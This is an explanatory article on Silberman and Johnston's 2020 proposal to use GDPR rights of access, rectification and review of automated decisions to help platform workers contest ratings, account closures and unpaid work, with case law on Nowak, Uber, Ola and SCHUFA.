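# Silberman and Johnston on using the GDPR to improve platform work

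## The 2020 paper and its case that ratings are personal data

Labour platforms are websites and apps that connect workers with paid tasks, such as Uber for car journeys, Deliveroo for meals and Upwork for freelance projects. Most treat their workers as self-employed, and many manage them through ratings and automated systems. In 2020 the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research and training centre for Europe's unions, published Silberman and Johnston's working paper *Using GDPR to improve legal clarity and working conditions*. They argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018, can help platform workers contest opaque ratings, arbitrary suspensions and refusals to pay. They also draft a code of conduct to settle how the law applies to platforms.

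Michael "Six" Silberman worked at the time in the crowdsourcing project of IG Metall, the German manufacturing union. According to the University of Oxford's *Six Silberman*, he had also co-founded Turkopticon, a system that lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate their clients. Hannah Johnston, a geographer, was finishing a doctorate on New York taxi drivers at Queen's University in Ontario in January 2020, and became a postdoctoral fellow at Northeastern University in Boston the same year. The drivers cannot bargain collectively because they are independent contractors. She told the On the Move Partnership in *Labour Organizing On the Move* (2020) that they had gone to the city's taxi regulator instead, and had won a cap on new vehicles and a minimum rate of pay. The GDPR paper has a similar idea, that workers who cannot bargain should look for a regulator whose rules already cover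 them.

Silberman and Johnston wrote mainly for trade unions, and hoped to start a discussion among them at European level. The ETUI followed up with a webinar on 15 July 2020, at which Silberman spoke and an official of the European Trade Union Confederation commented. The ETUI's notice of the webinar, *GDPR and privacy issues* (2020), presents the GDPR as a tool for unions to use at the workplace.

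### Procedural problems and the gap in employment law

Silberman and Johnston address what they call "procedural problems": opaque rating systems, arbitrary suspension and nonpayment, and clients or operators who do not respond. These complaints are more about how platforms and clients make decisions than about rates of pay. *Working on digital labour platforms* (Johnston, Caia and colleagues, 2020), a trade union guide that Silberman co-wrote, describes platforms that let clients keep finished work they refuse to pay for, reviewers who blame workers for things outside their control, and technical faults that lock people out of their accounts, with workers bearing the losses.

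The guide describes one such dispute, over a fee of €8. In 2018 a worker in Germany took photographs in a shop, and the platform refused to pay because GPS data from his phone put him more than five kilometres away. He took the matter to an Ombuds Office that IG Metall and a group of German platforms had set up under a voluntary code. The office found that the shop was near several national borders, where overlapping wireless networks make location data unreliable, and the platform paid. He was lucky to have this option, since only a handful of platforms take part in such schemes.

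Employment law gives self-employed workers little help. When a platform closes a worker's account, known as deactivation, this does not legally count as a dismissal, and the platform often need not give a reason. Self-employed workers mostly could not bargain collectively either, because the prevailing reading of competition law in 2020 barred them from negotiating together. They could sue to be declared employees, and some won. In January 2019, for example, a Dutch court ruled for Deliveroo's couriers. But Johnston and colleagues describe this route as "long, arduous, and expensive", and they accept that many online freelancers really are self-employed and would not benefit from a victory for couriers.

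Another EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, in force from July 2020, requires platforms to give written reasons when they suspend a business user. Silberman (2019) discussed it in *Love letters from Brussels*, a talk he gave in Berlin that November. He thought it could be a big help but found its scope too narrow, because it protects people who sell to consumers and so appears to leave out workers whose clients are companies.

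The GDPR protects "data subjects", meaning identifiable living people, whatever type of contract they work under. It also applies to platforms with headquarters outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. This matters for online work, where the client, platform and worker may be in three different countries.

The main terms and rights are these:

- Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process them, here usually the platform and sometimes its client.
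- An access request, under Article 15, obliges the controller to hand over a copy of a person's data and to explain how it uses them.
- Rectification, under Article 16, is the right to have the controller correct inaccurate data.
- Portability, under Article 20, lets people receive certain data in a structured, machine-readable format and move them elsewhere. It covers only data that the person has provided, so a review from a client probably falls outside it.
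- Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions: those that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no meaningful human judgement.
- A data protection authority is the national regulator that enforces all this and can impose fines. It can also approve a voluntary code for one sector under Article 40, which is the kind of code the paper drafts.

In their abstract Silberman and Johnston name access, rectification and automated decisions, but not portability.

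### Why a rating would count as personal data

These rights apply only to personal data. If a rating is not personal data, a worker has no right under the GDPR to see or dispute it, so the authors' whole approach depends on ratings counting as personal data.

The fullest official reading of that definition is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007). The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the GDPR replaced it with the European Data Protection Board. The opinion splits the definition into four elements: "any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable", and "natural person". A rating easily meets three of them. Opinions count as information, whether or not they are true, and one of the Working Party's examples is "Titius is a good worker and merits promotion". The worker is a natural person. The platform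 can identify that person from its account records, even if the client sees only a username.

The difficult phrase is "relating to", because a client who gives a translation two stars seems to have judged the translation and not the translator. The Working Party said that information can relate to someone through its content, because it is about them; through its purpose, because someone uses it to evaluate or influence them; or through its result, because its use affects their rights or interests. Any one of these is enough, as SCL's *Tissue Samples and Graffiti*, a legal commentary on the opinion, points out. One of the opinion's examples is close to platform work. A taxi company tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to each customer. The data are about cars, and the company does not collect them to assess anybody, but they can also relate to the drivers, because the company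 could use them to check how the drivers work.

The opinion was only advisory, but ten years later the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) turned its test into case law in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and used a provision for frivolous or vexatious complaints to decline to investigate. Three Irish courts left that decision in place before the Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU.

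The CJEU found for Nowak. It held that information relates to a person when it is linked to them "by reason of its content, purpose or effect", and that both his exam answers and the examiner's comments met this test. It did not matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, since the institute could match the number on it to a name. The court was interpreting the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR keeps the same core definition of personal data.

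The examiner's comments are the part relevant to platforms, because a comment on an exam answer is much like a rating of a finished task.

| Link to the person | Examiner's comment in *Nowak* | Client's rating on a labour platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An opinion of how the candidate performed | An opinion of how the worker did the task |
| Purpose | To record an evaluation of the candidate | To rank workers and help clients choose among them |
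| Effect | Can help or hinder entry to a profession | Can raise or lower income and access to further work |

Ratings can affect workers' pay and hours. Johnston and colleagues quote an Upwork freelancer who says a high job success score lets people charge more to offset the platform's fees. In Spain, couriers testified in court that they worked up to 70 hours a week to keep their scores high. Ratings therefore relate to workers and are their personal data, so the platform must tell workers that the data exist, give them copies and correct errors. Johnston and colleagues apply the same argument to reviews, classifications of people's work, and the data behind account closures and the granting or withdrawal of qualifications.

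### The "content only" reading

In his Berlin talk, Silberman reported that the Irish Data Protection Commissioner read the definition more narrowly, looking only at content. On that view, a rating of a piece of work is about the work, so the worker has no rights in it. He saw this as a problem for the EU as well as for workers, because the same law was being applied differently from country to country. His slide cites no decision or guidance from the regulator, so it is hard to tell how settled the policy was.

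A narrow reading of "personal data" had precedent. UK courts and regulators had at one stage asked whether information affected a person's privacy, and a mere mention of the person was not enough. In 2014 the CJEU held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the judgment directly contradicted Opinion 4/2007 and left people with far fewer rights over data that others use to make decisions about them.

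After *Nowak*, though, the content-only reading is very hard to defend. The judges wrote "content, purpose *or* effect", so a link through purpose or effect is enough. They also interpreted content broadly. An examiner's comments are about answers on a page, yet the CJEU treated them as an opinion of the candidate's performance. A client's two-star rating of a translation similarly looks like an opinion of the translator's performance, so ratings should qualify as personal data on content alone.

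All three links were present in *Nowak*, and the Court stressed that an exam exists to establish how one particular person performs. Star ratings fit that description well. The labels that YouTube's software puts on videos, such as "violence" or "controversial and sensitive events", fit it less well, because they sort videos for advertisers and affect the creator mainly by determining whether a video earns money. For data like these, the argument relies on effect, and the Court did not have to decide in *Nowak* whether effect alone is enough.

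Purtova (2018) argues in *The law of everything* that, under a test this broad, almost any information may come to relate to somebody in purpose or effect as sensors and data analysis spread, and data protection law will then apply to everything. The Article 29 Working Party had already warned against overstretching the rules, but it thought it better to keep the definition wide and use the flexibility in the rules themselves. Purtova's objection may hold in general, but ratings are a weak example of it, because a platform ties each one to a single account and uses it to judge the person behind that account.

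As a remedy, Silberman proposed that the European Data Protection Board officially adopt Opinion 4/2007. Johnston and colleagues repeated the proposal and wanted national authorities to treat the opinion as binding. These steps would probably have been useful, though more for the opinion's worked examples than for its legal force, since *Nowak* had already settled the basic test.

### What stands between the right and its use

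Even if ratings are personal data, a worker may not be able to get a better one. The CJEU said in *Nowak* that a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to "correct" wrong answers after an exam. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew, including mistakes. The script would be inaccurate if it had been mixed up with another candidate's, and the examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they misrecorded what the examiner thought. By analogy, a worker could correct a rating that belonged to somebody else's job, but would have a much weaker case for correcting one that accurately records an unfair client's opinion.

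A rating may also be the client's personal data. The Court accepted that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner as well as the candidate, and that the same information can be personal data for several people. The worker's claim still stands, but under Article 15(4) the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. A driver who sees each rating next to the time of the trip can work out which passenger left it. An average over many trips avoids that problem, but gives the driver much less information about what went wrong.

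Trade secrets raise a similar conflict, since a platform may say that disclosure would expose how its ranking system works. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets are a legitimate concern but should not be a reason to refuse all information.

In 2020 Johnston and colleagues also found that platforms seemed unsure of their duties under the GDPR and that workers had only just begun to explore what they could do with their own data. Research, at least, has progressed slowly since then. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes earlier work on opaque ratings as theoretical and identifies few researchers who have exercised GDPR rights collectively.

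Enforcement may be the most serious weakness, and the guide gives an example. In 2019 Jörg Sprave, a German video creator who had founded a "YouTubers Union", asked Google Ireland for the labels on his videos and any evaluations of him personally. YouTube replied after three months. It admitted that the data existed and had significant consequences, and it did not dispute that they were personal data. But it refused to hand them over, saying that disclosure would help "bad actors" get around its safeguards against abuse. By March 2020 neither Google Ireland nor the Irish regulator had given a legal justification for the refusal.

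## Obtaining and correcting the data a platform holds

Sprave had sent Google Ireland an access request, the more formal of two ways to get data from a platform. The other is to use a download button in the app or account settings. GDPoweR (2024), a practical guide from a European research project of the same name, covers the advantages and disadvantages of the options for food delivery and ride-hailing workers and includes template letters.

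### Making the request

The download takes a few clicks, and the worker doesn't have to write to anyone. But the platform has decided in advance what goes into the file. A courier may find every delivery and payment there, but no scores or internal notes.

An access request takes longer and covers more. The controller must provide a copy of the data and state why it uses them, who receives them, how long it keeps them and where it got them. For solely automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex. The first copy is free, and the worker does not have to give a reason. The CJEU confirmed this in October 2023, in a case about a patient who wanted dental records for a possible claim against the dentist.

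Platforms may ask for proof of identity only if they have reasonable doubts about who is making the request. ULD's *Die Auskunft nach Art. 15 DSGVO als elementares Recht der Betroffenen* (2025), a set of slides from a German data protection authority, cites a Berlin court that expected controllers to explain such doubts case by case. A worker who writes from the e-mail address on the account should usually avoid being asked for proof.

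It makes sense to use both the download and a letter, starting with the download. The worker can compare the file with the platform's privacy notice and with what the app displays. If the app shows an acceptance rate that the file lacks, the worker can ask about that specific omission. The letter can also request each rating with its date and the job it concerns, any scores or categories, staff notes and GPS records. A list like this is harder for the platform to dismiss than a demand for "everything".

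The worker should also say which format they want. Article 15 requires the platform to use a common electronic form, and the platform may think a PDF is enough. The right to data portability requires a file that software can read, such as a table with one row per trip, but it covers only data the worker has provided. Regulators interpret this to include data the worker generates by using the app, such as GPS traces, but not the scores the platform calculates from it.

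### Correcting a rating

In an invented example, a courier has 20 ratings, eighteen of 5 and two of 1, so her average is 4.6. Both 1s are mistakes. One is for an order that a different courier delivered, and the other came from a customer who thought 1 was the top mark. Without them, her average would be 5.0.

If the app shows her only the 4.6, she cannot know any of this, because twelve 5s and eight 4s would give the same average. She needs the individual ratings to see that two of them stand out.

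An anonymised list, with no dates or order numbers, would show the courier her two ratings of 1 but not which deliveries they came from, so she could not prove that someone else had carried one of the orders. The platform can match each rating to an order. As a compromise, it could check suspicious ratings against its delivery records when a courier asks, without revealing who the customers were. The courier would still have to trust the platform's answer or ask a regulator to check it.

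Once she knows which ratings are wrong, she can ask for rectification under Article 16 and explain each mistake. The platform again has a month to respond. Under Article 18 she can ask it to restrict its use of the disputed ratings while it checks them, which is important if a lower average means she is getting less work.

Both mistakes should count as inaccuracies under *Nowak*, although she may need the confused customer to confirm that the 1 was a slip.

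If a customer gave her a 1 because the restaurant was slow, the platform can probably keep the rating, since it records a real opinion, even if an unfair one. She could still ask for a note saying that the restaurant caused the delay, because Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement. She could also argue that the rating is inaccurate as a measure of her performance, which is what the platform uses it for. *Nowak* gives this argument some support, but it would be harder to win.

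Silberman and Johnston (2020) want workers to be able to correct "inaccurate, unfair, or otherwise inappropriate ratings" (*GDPR and labor platforms*, slides for an ETUI webinar). This goes further than the text of Article 16 of the GDPR, which mentions only inaccurate and incomplete data.

### When the platform refuses

Sprave never got as far as asking for a correction. YouTube does not tell creators when it labels a video, and it keeps the full list of labels secret, so a creator cannot tell whether the software has misclassified a particular video. Johnston and colleagues report that in 2019 creators found through independent research that videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title immediately lost their advertising. YouTube said it had no such policy.

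YouTube's concern that "bad actors" would exploit the information had some basis, because someone who learns exactly what triggers a label can try to avoid it. But this is a better reason for withholding the detection rules than for withholding every label on a creator's own videos.

Sprave's YouTubers Union and IG Metall started a joint campaign, FairTube, in July 2019. According to IndustriALL's *Organizing YouTube*, they raised the prospect of a lawsuit over false self-employment and breaches of the GDPR. By March 2020, Sprave was talking to YouTube's managers again.

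A worker whose request is refused can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, or both. A complaint is free and does not require a lawyer, and the authority can order the platform to comply. The main drawback is delay. In January 2019, the privacy organisation noyb complained about YouTube and seven other streaming services because none had fully answered an access request. In August 2025, noyb announced that the Austrian authority had ordered YouTube to comply (*YouTube ordered to honour user’s right of access*, 2025). YouTube had withheld even basic information, such as why it processed the data and who received them.

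Courts can attach a penalty to an order, which gives a platform a stronger reason to obey. But a lawsuit costs money, and hardly anyone would bring one over a single rating. Article 80 lets some non-profit bodies act for the people concerned, which would spread the cost. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) studied ten EU countries and found that hardly anyone uses Article 80. So far, drivers backed by an organisation have brought the most important access cases.

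### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Four Uber drivers in the UK spent almost a year asking the company for their GPS records and their total time on the platform. They wanted to calculate their hourly pay and what Uber owed them in living wages and holiday pay. They had little success and sued in March 2019, according to Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories*.

Larger cases followed in Amsterdam, where drivers who worked in the UK sued Uber and the Dutch company of Ola, an Indian ride-hailing firm. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and pool their data, supported them. The case summaries do not mention Silberman and Johnston, and the drivers' first lawsuit came before the 2020 paper. The cases therefore test the paper's argument but did not result from it.

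The district court ruled mostly in the companies' favour on 11 March 2021. Ten drivers had asked Uber for data to use in employment matters, and the court largely accepted Uber's refusal, according to *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. But the court rejected the companies' claim that collecting data for such purposes was an abuse of the GDPR.

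The drivers suing Ola did a little better. Ola gave each driver an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score", and used them in automated decisions about work and pay. According to Eurofound's *District court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information*, the court ordered Ola to release the information it had used to create both, along with anonymised passenger ratings. But it found the drivers' request for all their personal data too general.

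On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a much broader view of the drivers' rights.

| What the drivers wanted | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From Uber: how it matches drivers with trips, sets prices in advance and calculates average ratings | Mostly refused | Uber was wrong to refuse |
| From Ola: the earning profile and fraud score | Ola must release the information behind them | Ola must give enough detail for drivers to understand and challenge decisions |
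| A portable file | Ola need not change its format | A PDF is not enough, from either company |

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summaries of the Uber and Ola appeals, the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. The Uber summary adds that the company had one month to comply or face a penalty.

The companies had also relied on trade secrets, but the court held that these did not justify withholding information drivers needed to understand an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* has a misleading title, since these cases were about data and not employment status, but it reports that the court also rejected the platforms' argument that telling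 workers about fraud allegations would undermine their security. YouTube had given Sprave a very similar excuse.

The ruling on PDFs matters because a driver who receives a PDF of 500 trips might have to retype it to calculate an hourly wage. With a proper table, the driver can calculate it in a spreadsheet and combine the results with those of colleagues.

These judgments support Silberman and Johnston's view of access. The courts treated passenger ratings as data drivers could request, and the parties argued mostly about how much detail the companies had to give. The courts dealt much less with correction, because the drivers were still trying to find out what the companies held. The drivers needed an appeal and two more years to get most of what they had asked for.

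### Explanations, trade secrets and abusive requests

Unlike a Dutch appeal judgment, the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR binds courts in other EU countries. In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations of automated decisions and trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result.

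The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The agency might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. A platform could tell the invented courier, for example, that with an average of 5.0 instead of 4.6 it would have offered her the Friday evening shift. This right applies to solely automated decisions, so a platform can still argue that a person made the choice.

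A company that says disclosure would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This helps with ratings, because a platform that fears exposing its ranking system or a customer's identity can no longer decide by itself what to withhold. The ruling gives companies more protection than the Amsterdam judgment seems to, because the authority or court may still decide to keep some details secret.

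In March 2026 the CJEU set a limit on access requests. Someone living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for their personal data thirteen days later. The company refused, citing reports that this person regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested data and then claimed compensation. The person claimed at least €1,000 from Brillen Rottler.

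In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that a company may refuse even a first access request if it proves that the person made it to manufacture a claim for compensation. A history of similar requests and claims can count as evidence. People can receive compensation for a breach of the right of access if they show that they suffered actual damage, but not if their own conduct was its main cause.

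Most workers should have little to fear from this. A driver's data come from driving, not from a subscription taken out to set up a lawsuit, and checking ratings or pay records is a normal reason to request them. A union that sends hundreds of template letters might still face the accusation, so it would be wise to have members say what they want to check. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR that would give companies more grounds to refuse requests.

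### What workers got back

The GDPoweR project tried out access requests on a larger scale between 2023 and 2025, with workers in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research's *Recovering workers’ data to negotiate and monitor collective agreements* describes the method. Workers requested their data under the GDPR and donated the files to researchers, who analysed them with the workers. The project also held data recovery workshops in each country.

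The requests produced usable data. In Spain, a report by Fundación 1º de Mayo, a research foundation linked to the union CCOO, lists what companies supplied under eight headings: personal details, working time, deliveries, payment, GPS data, performance, communication and app usage. The foundation compared some of these records with the collective agreement at Just Eat, a food delivery company. It checked one worker's records from November 2022 to July 2024 for compliance with the rules on working hours. It also looked for blocks of ten consecutive working days between rest periods.

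This use of the GDPR is practical and does not require correcting any data. The agreement already sets the rules, and the company's records help show whether it follows them. Workers in the project also used their data to challenge deactivations.

Some workers feared retaliation if they asked for their data. This is a serious problem because each person has to exercise the right individually, and a courier who depends on an app for income may not want to send its operator a legal demand. The law can do little about this fear, but a union can make it harder to single anyone out by organising many requests at once.

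### From individual files to bargaining

Even a complete file may not change much. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, observes that scholars tend to assume workers could challenge mistakes through litigation, consultation and collective bargaining if they had the data. But the file may be hard to understand, and an individual who understands it may still have no legal claim. For example, a driver who discovers that waiting time has cut her hourly pay by a third cannot use the GDPR to demand a higher rate.

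The data a platform provides can be hard to interpret. Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project* reports that Guillaume, an Uber driver in Geneva from 2017 to 2022, obtained data from Uber but found that making sense of it was "no easy task", even with help from two specialist organisations, PersonalData.io and HestiaLabs. Most drivers have no such help. Unions have begun to teach these skills. Geyer's *Using GDPR for workers and union goals* (2025) offers training in making requests, analysing the results and using them.

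Data become more useful when workers combine them, which is the best reply to the objection. One driver's file cannot show whether a fall in income comes from bad luck or a change in the pay system, but files from a hundred drivers might, particularly if they cover the same city and months. Pooling data was the plan behind the UK drivers' requests and is still the aim of Worker Info Exchange. It says in a report on the Brave New Europe site that it wants to build collective stores of data so that workers understand their conditions better and gain bargaining power. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a chapter on the Uber and Ola judgments, likewise treats data rights as a way to challenge unequal power at work.

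Worker Info Exchange admits that relying on platforms for the data creates extra obstacles. A single company can hold up a project by sending incomplete or unusable files. Other groups, such as Driver's Seat Cooperative and WeClock, collect data on work and earnings themselves. This avoids the platform's refusals and delays, but it cannot uncover a fraud score or an internal note held only on the platform's servers. Workers who want to challenge those still need access requests.

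How workers can use pooled data also depends on whether they have an agreement with the platform. At Just Eat in Spain, unions could compare the records with an agreement the company had already signed. Self-employed workers on a platform that refuses to negotiate have no such agreement, so they can use the same records mainly as evidence for a campaign, a complaint or a lawsuit.

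## Contesting suspensions, account closures and unpaid work

A worker whose account is deactivated loses all jobs on the platform at once. To contest a suspension or deactivation, Silberman and Johnston suggest that the worker first make an access request for all the personal data behind the decision. If the data are inaccurate or incomplete, the worker can demand rectification and then argue that the platform had no good reason to act. They think the same approach works when a client or platform refuses to pay for finished work.

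If software made the decision alone, Article 22 also gives workers the right to have a person review it, to give their side and to contest the outcome. Silberman and Johnston's slides mention this right only for automated ratings, but it fits automated suspensions at least as well.

In the German dispute over an unpaid €8 fee for shop photographs, the worker could have requested the GPS record that put him in the wrong place, explained the error and asked the platform to correct it. A correction would have removed the platform's only reason for refusing to pay. However, Article 16 requires a platform to correct data but not to pay a fee. If the platform still refused to pay, he would have had to sue for breach of contract, using the corrected record as evidence, which hardly anyone would do for €8.

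### Contracts that allow closure for any reason

Silberman and Johnston admit that the GDPR may be of little use when a contract lets the platform shut workers out "for any or no reason". Correcting the data achieves little if the platform never needed a justification. They may concede slightly too much, because Article 22 covers how a platform makes a decision, not its reasons. Such a clause does not obviously allow software to close accounts on its own. But an employee of the platform could still close an account without explanation, leaving the worker little to contest.

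Silberman and Johnston point out that platforms covered by the Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) cannot reserve such a right. They must list the grounds for suspension and termination in their terms, in plain language. Silberman explains in his Berlin talk that before terminating an account, a platform must normally give 30 days' notice and written reasons, and must let the user clarify the facts. He also covers the regulation's rules on internal complaints and independent mediation. The regulation is more convenient than the GDPR in one respect, because workers get the reasons without having to request them.

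The regulation leaves out many of the people who need it. It excludes those whose clients are companies, and it applies only to "information society services". In 2017 the CJEU classified an Uber service in Spain as transport, so drivers may not be covered even though they carry consumers. Silberman wanted to remove both restrictions. ELW Network's *Rethinking labour law in the digitalisation era* (2020) also recommends extending the regulation to platform workers.

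### When Article 22 applies

Both conditions in Article 22, a significant effect and the lack of meaningful human involvement, can be disputed. Ending a worker's contract has a legal effect, and cutting off someone's main income is clearly significant. Small or short-lived effects are harder to classify. A single refusal to pay €8 may not be significant, but a hundred might be. People also disagree about whether a brief suspension is significant.

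Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority added that reviewers must actually use this authority when there is good reason to, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Having an employee click "confirm" on every alert would therefore not be enough. But workers cannot see what the employee does.

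A platform may use solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the worker, if a law authorises them, or if the worker has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis, because a courier who depends on an app for income can hardly refuse. Necessity is more plausible, particularly for fraud, since a platform might need to block an account within minutes to stop a driver from charging for fake trips. But a permanent closure could probably wait a day for someone to review it.

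Even when a platform relies on consent or contractual necessity, the worker still has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues point out in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that platforms cannot use their terms of service to make workers waive these rights.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. According to PPC Land, the new text would turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for platforms to argue that automation is necessary for the contract.

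### The Uber deactivation case

The most detailed test of human involvement came from four Uber drivers whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Uber told them the closures were final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the drivers got messages with no details of what they had supposedly done, while the other learned which behaviour had led to the closure.

Uber said that its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, that its risk team in Kraków investigated every case manually, and that two members of the team then made the final decision. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this on 11 March 2021 and held that the account closures were not solely automated. It accepted that software alone had imposed the earlier temporary blocks, but thought they were too short to have a significant effect.

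On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not provided enough evidence of what the two employees had done, and it had not contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act.

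The third driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. The distinction is reasonable, but a platform might respond by holding a five-minute scripted call before every closure and changing nothing else. An interview is useful evidence only if it can change the reviewer's mind. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software would be more informative. If they confirm 999 of 1,000 alerts, either the software is very accurate or the review adds little.

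Uber had to tell the three successful drivers which factors went into the decisions and roughly how much weight each had. The appeal was about information, so the court did not restore the drivers' accounts or decide whether they had committed fraud.

Uber did not fully comply. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties to two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the case, reported in its press release *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. The union said Uber also tried again to argue that the decisions were not automated.

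The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model, and refused to cap the penalty. But she found the company's explanation to a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

### The judgment that ordered reinstatement

People sometimes confuse this case with another from 2021, in which the same district court did order Uber to reinstate drivers. That second case involved five drivers from the UK and one from the Netherlands, according to International Employment Lawyer. The court declared that Uber's decisions to deactivate them were solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber had one week to restore the accounts and had to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

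This was a default judgment, meaning that Uber did not take part in the case. The Dutch law professor Zwenne (2022) dates it to 24 February 2021, about two weeks before the same court accepted Uber's account of its human review in the other case. Uber's absence helps explain why the two results differ. Uber said it would contest the judgment. The judgment shows that a Dutch court can order reinstatement under Article 22, but it is weak evidence that drivers would win a contested case.

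### Scores that people follow

The appeal court also limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš disagreed, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 had granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

Later in 2023 the CJEU addressed part of this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely advised lenders, who made the decisions.

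The CJEU held in December that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not have to explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

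This could matter a lot on freelance platforms. If a platform calculates a reliability score for each translator and clients almost never hire anyone below 80, the score largely determines who gets work, even though clients make the final choice. Under *SCHUFA*, a translator could argue that the score is a decision by the platform. The argument would be weaker for a simple average of clients' ratings, because people gave those ratings and the software only averaged them.

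It is less clear how *SCHUFA* applies when one company calculates the score and acts on it, as Uber did with suspected fraud. The gap that worried the court hardly exists there, because that company has all the information. Still, it would be odd if a platform could avoid Article 22 by employing someone to follow its own score when a separate lender could not. The Platform Work Directive deals with account closures more directly by requiring a human to make the decision.

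### Automated deductions and pay

No court seems to have ruled on Silberman and Johnston's argument about nonpayment in the form they gave it. The closest case is the one against Ola, which the district court decided in March 2021, on the same day as the Uber deactivation case. Ola's software could mark a trip invalid and deduct money from the driver's earnings. The court found that these deductions involved no person and fell under Article 22, so Ola had to explain the main criteria behind them. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) describes the ruling as breaking new ground for workers under algorithmic management. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision.

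The Ola ruling supports Silberman and Johnston's view that data protection law applies to decisions about pay. A platform that automatically rejects a finished task and withholds the fee is doing something very similar to what Ola did. But the ruling only gave drivers an explanation, which they would still have to use to get their money back. On many freelance platforms, a client rejects the work personally, so Article 22 would not apply.

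A much broader collective claim against Uber concerns how the company sets pay in general. According to Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, Uber violates Article 22 by letting software decide which trips drivers get and how much they earn. The foundation is claiming damages for people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK and six EU countries.

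The foundation obtained trip records through access requests and hired the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses from them. Oxera provisionally found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK the figures were 66.7% and £5,337. These estimates come from one side of a lawsuit, and the foundation will still have to show that automated decisions caused the losses, rather than, for example, a rise in the number of drivers.

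### Fines in Italy and the Netherlands

Workers who cannot afford a lawsuit can hope that a regulator will act. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million, partly because of how they used algorithms to manage couriers. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024.

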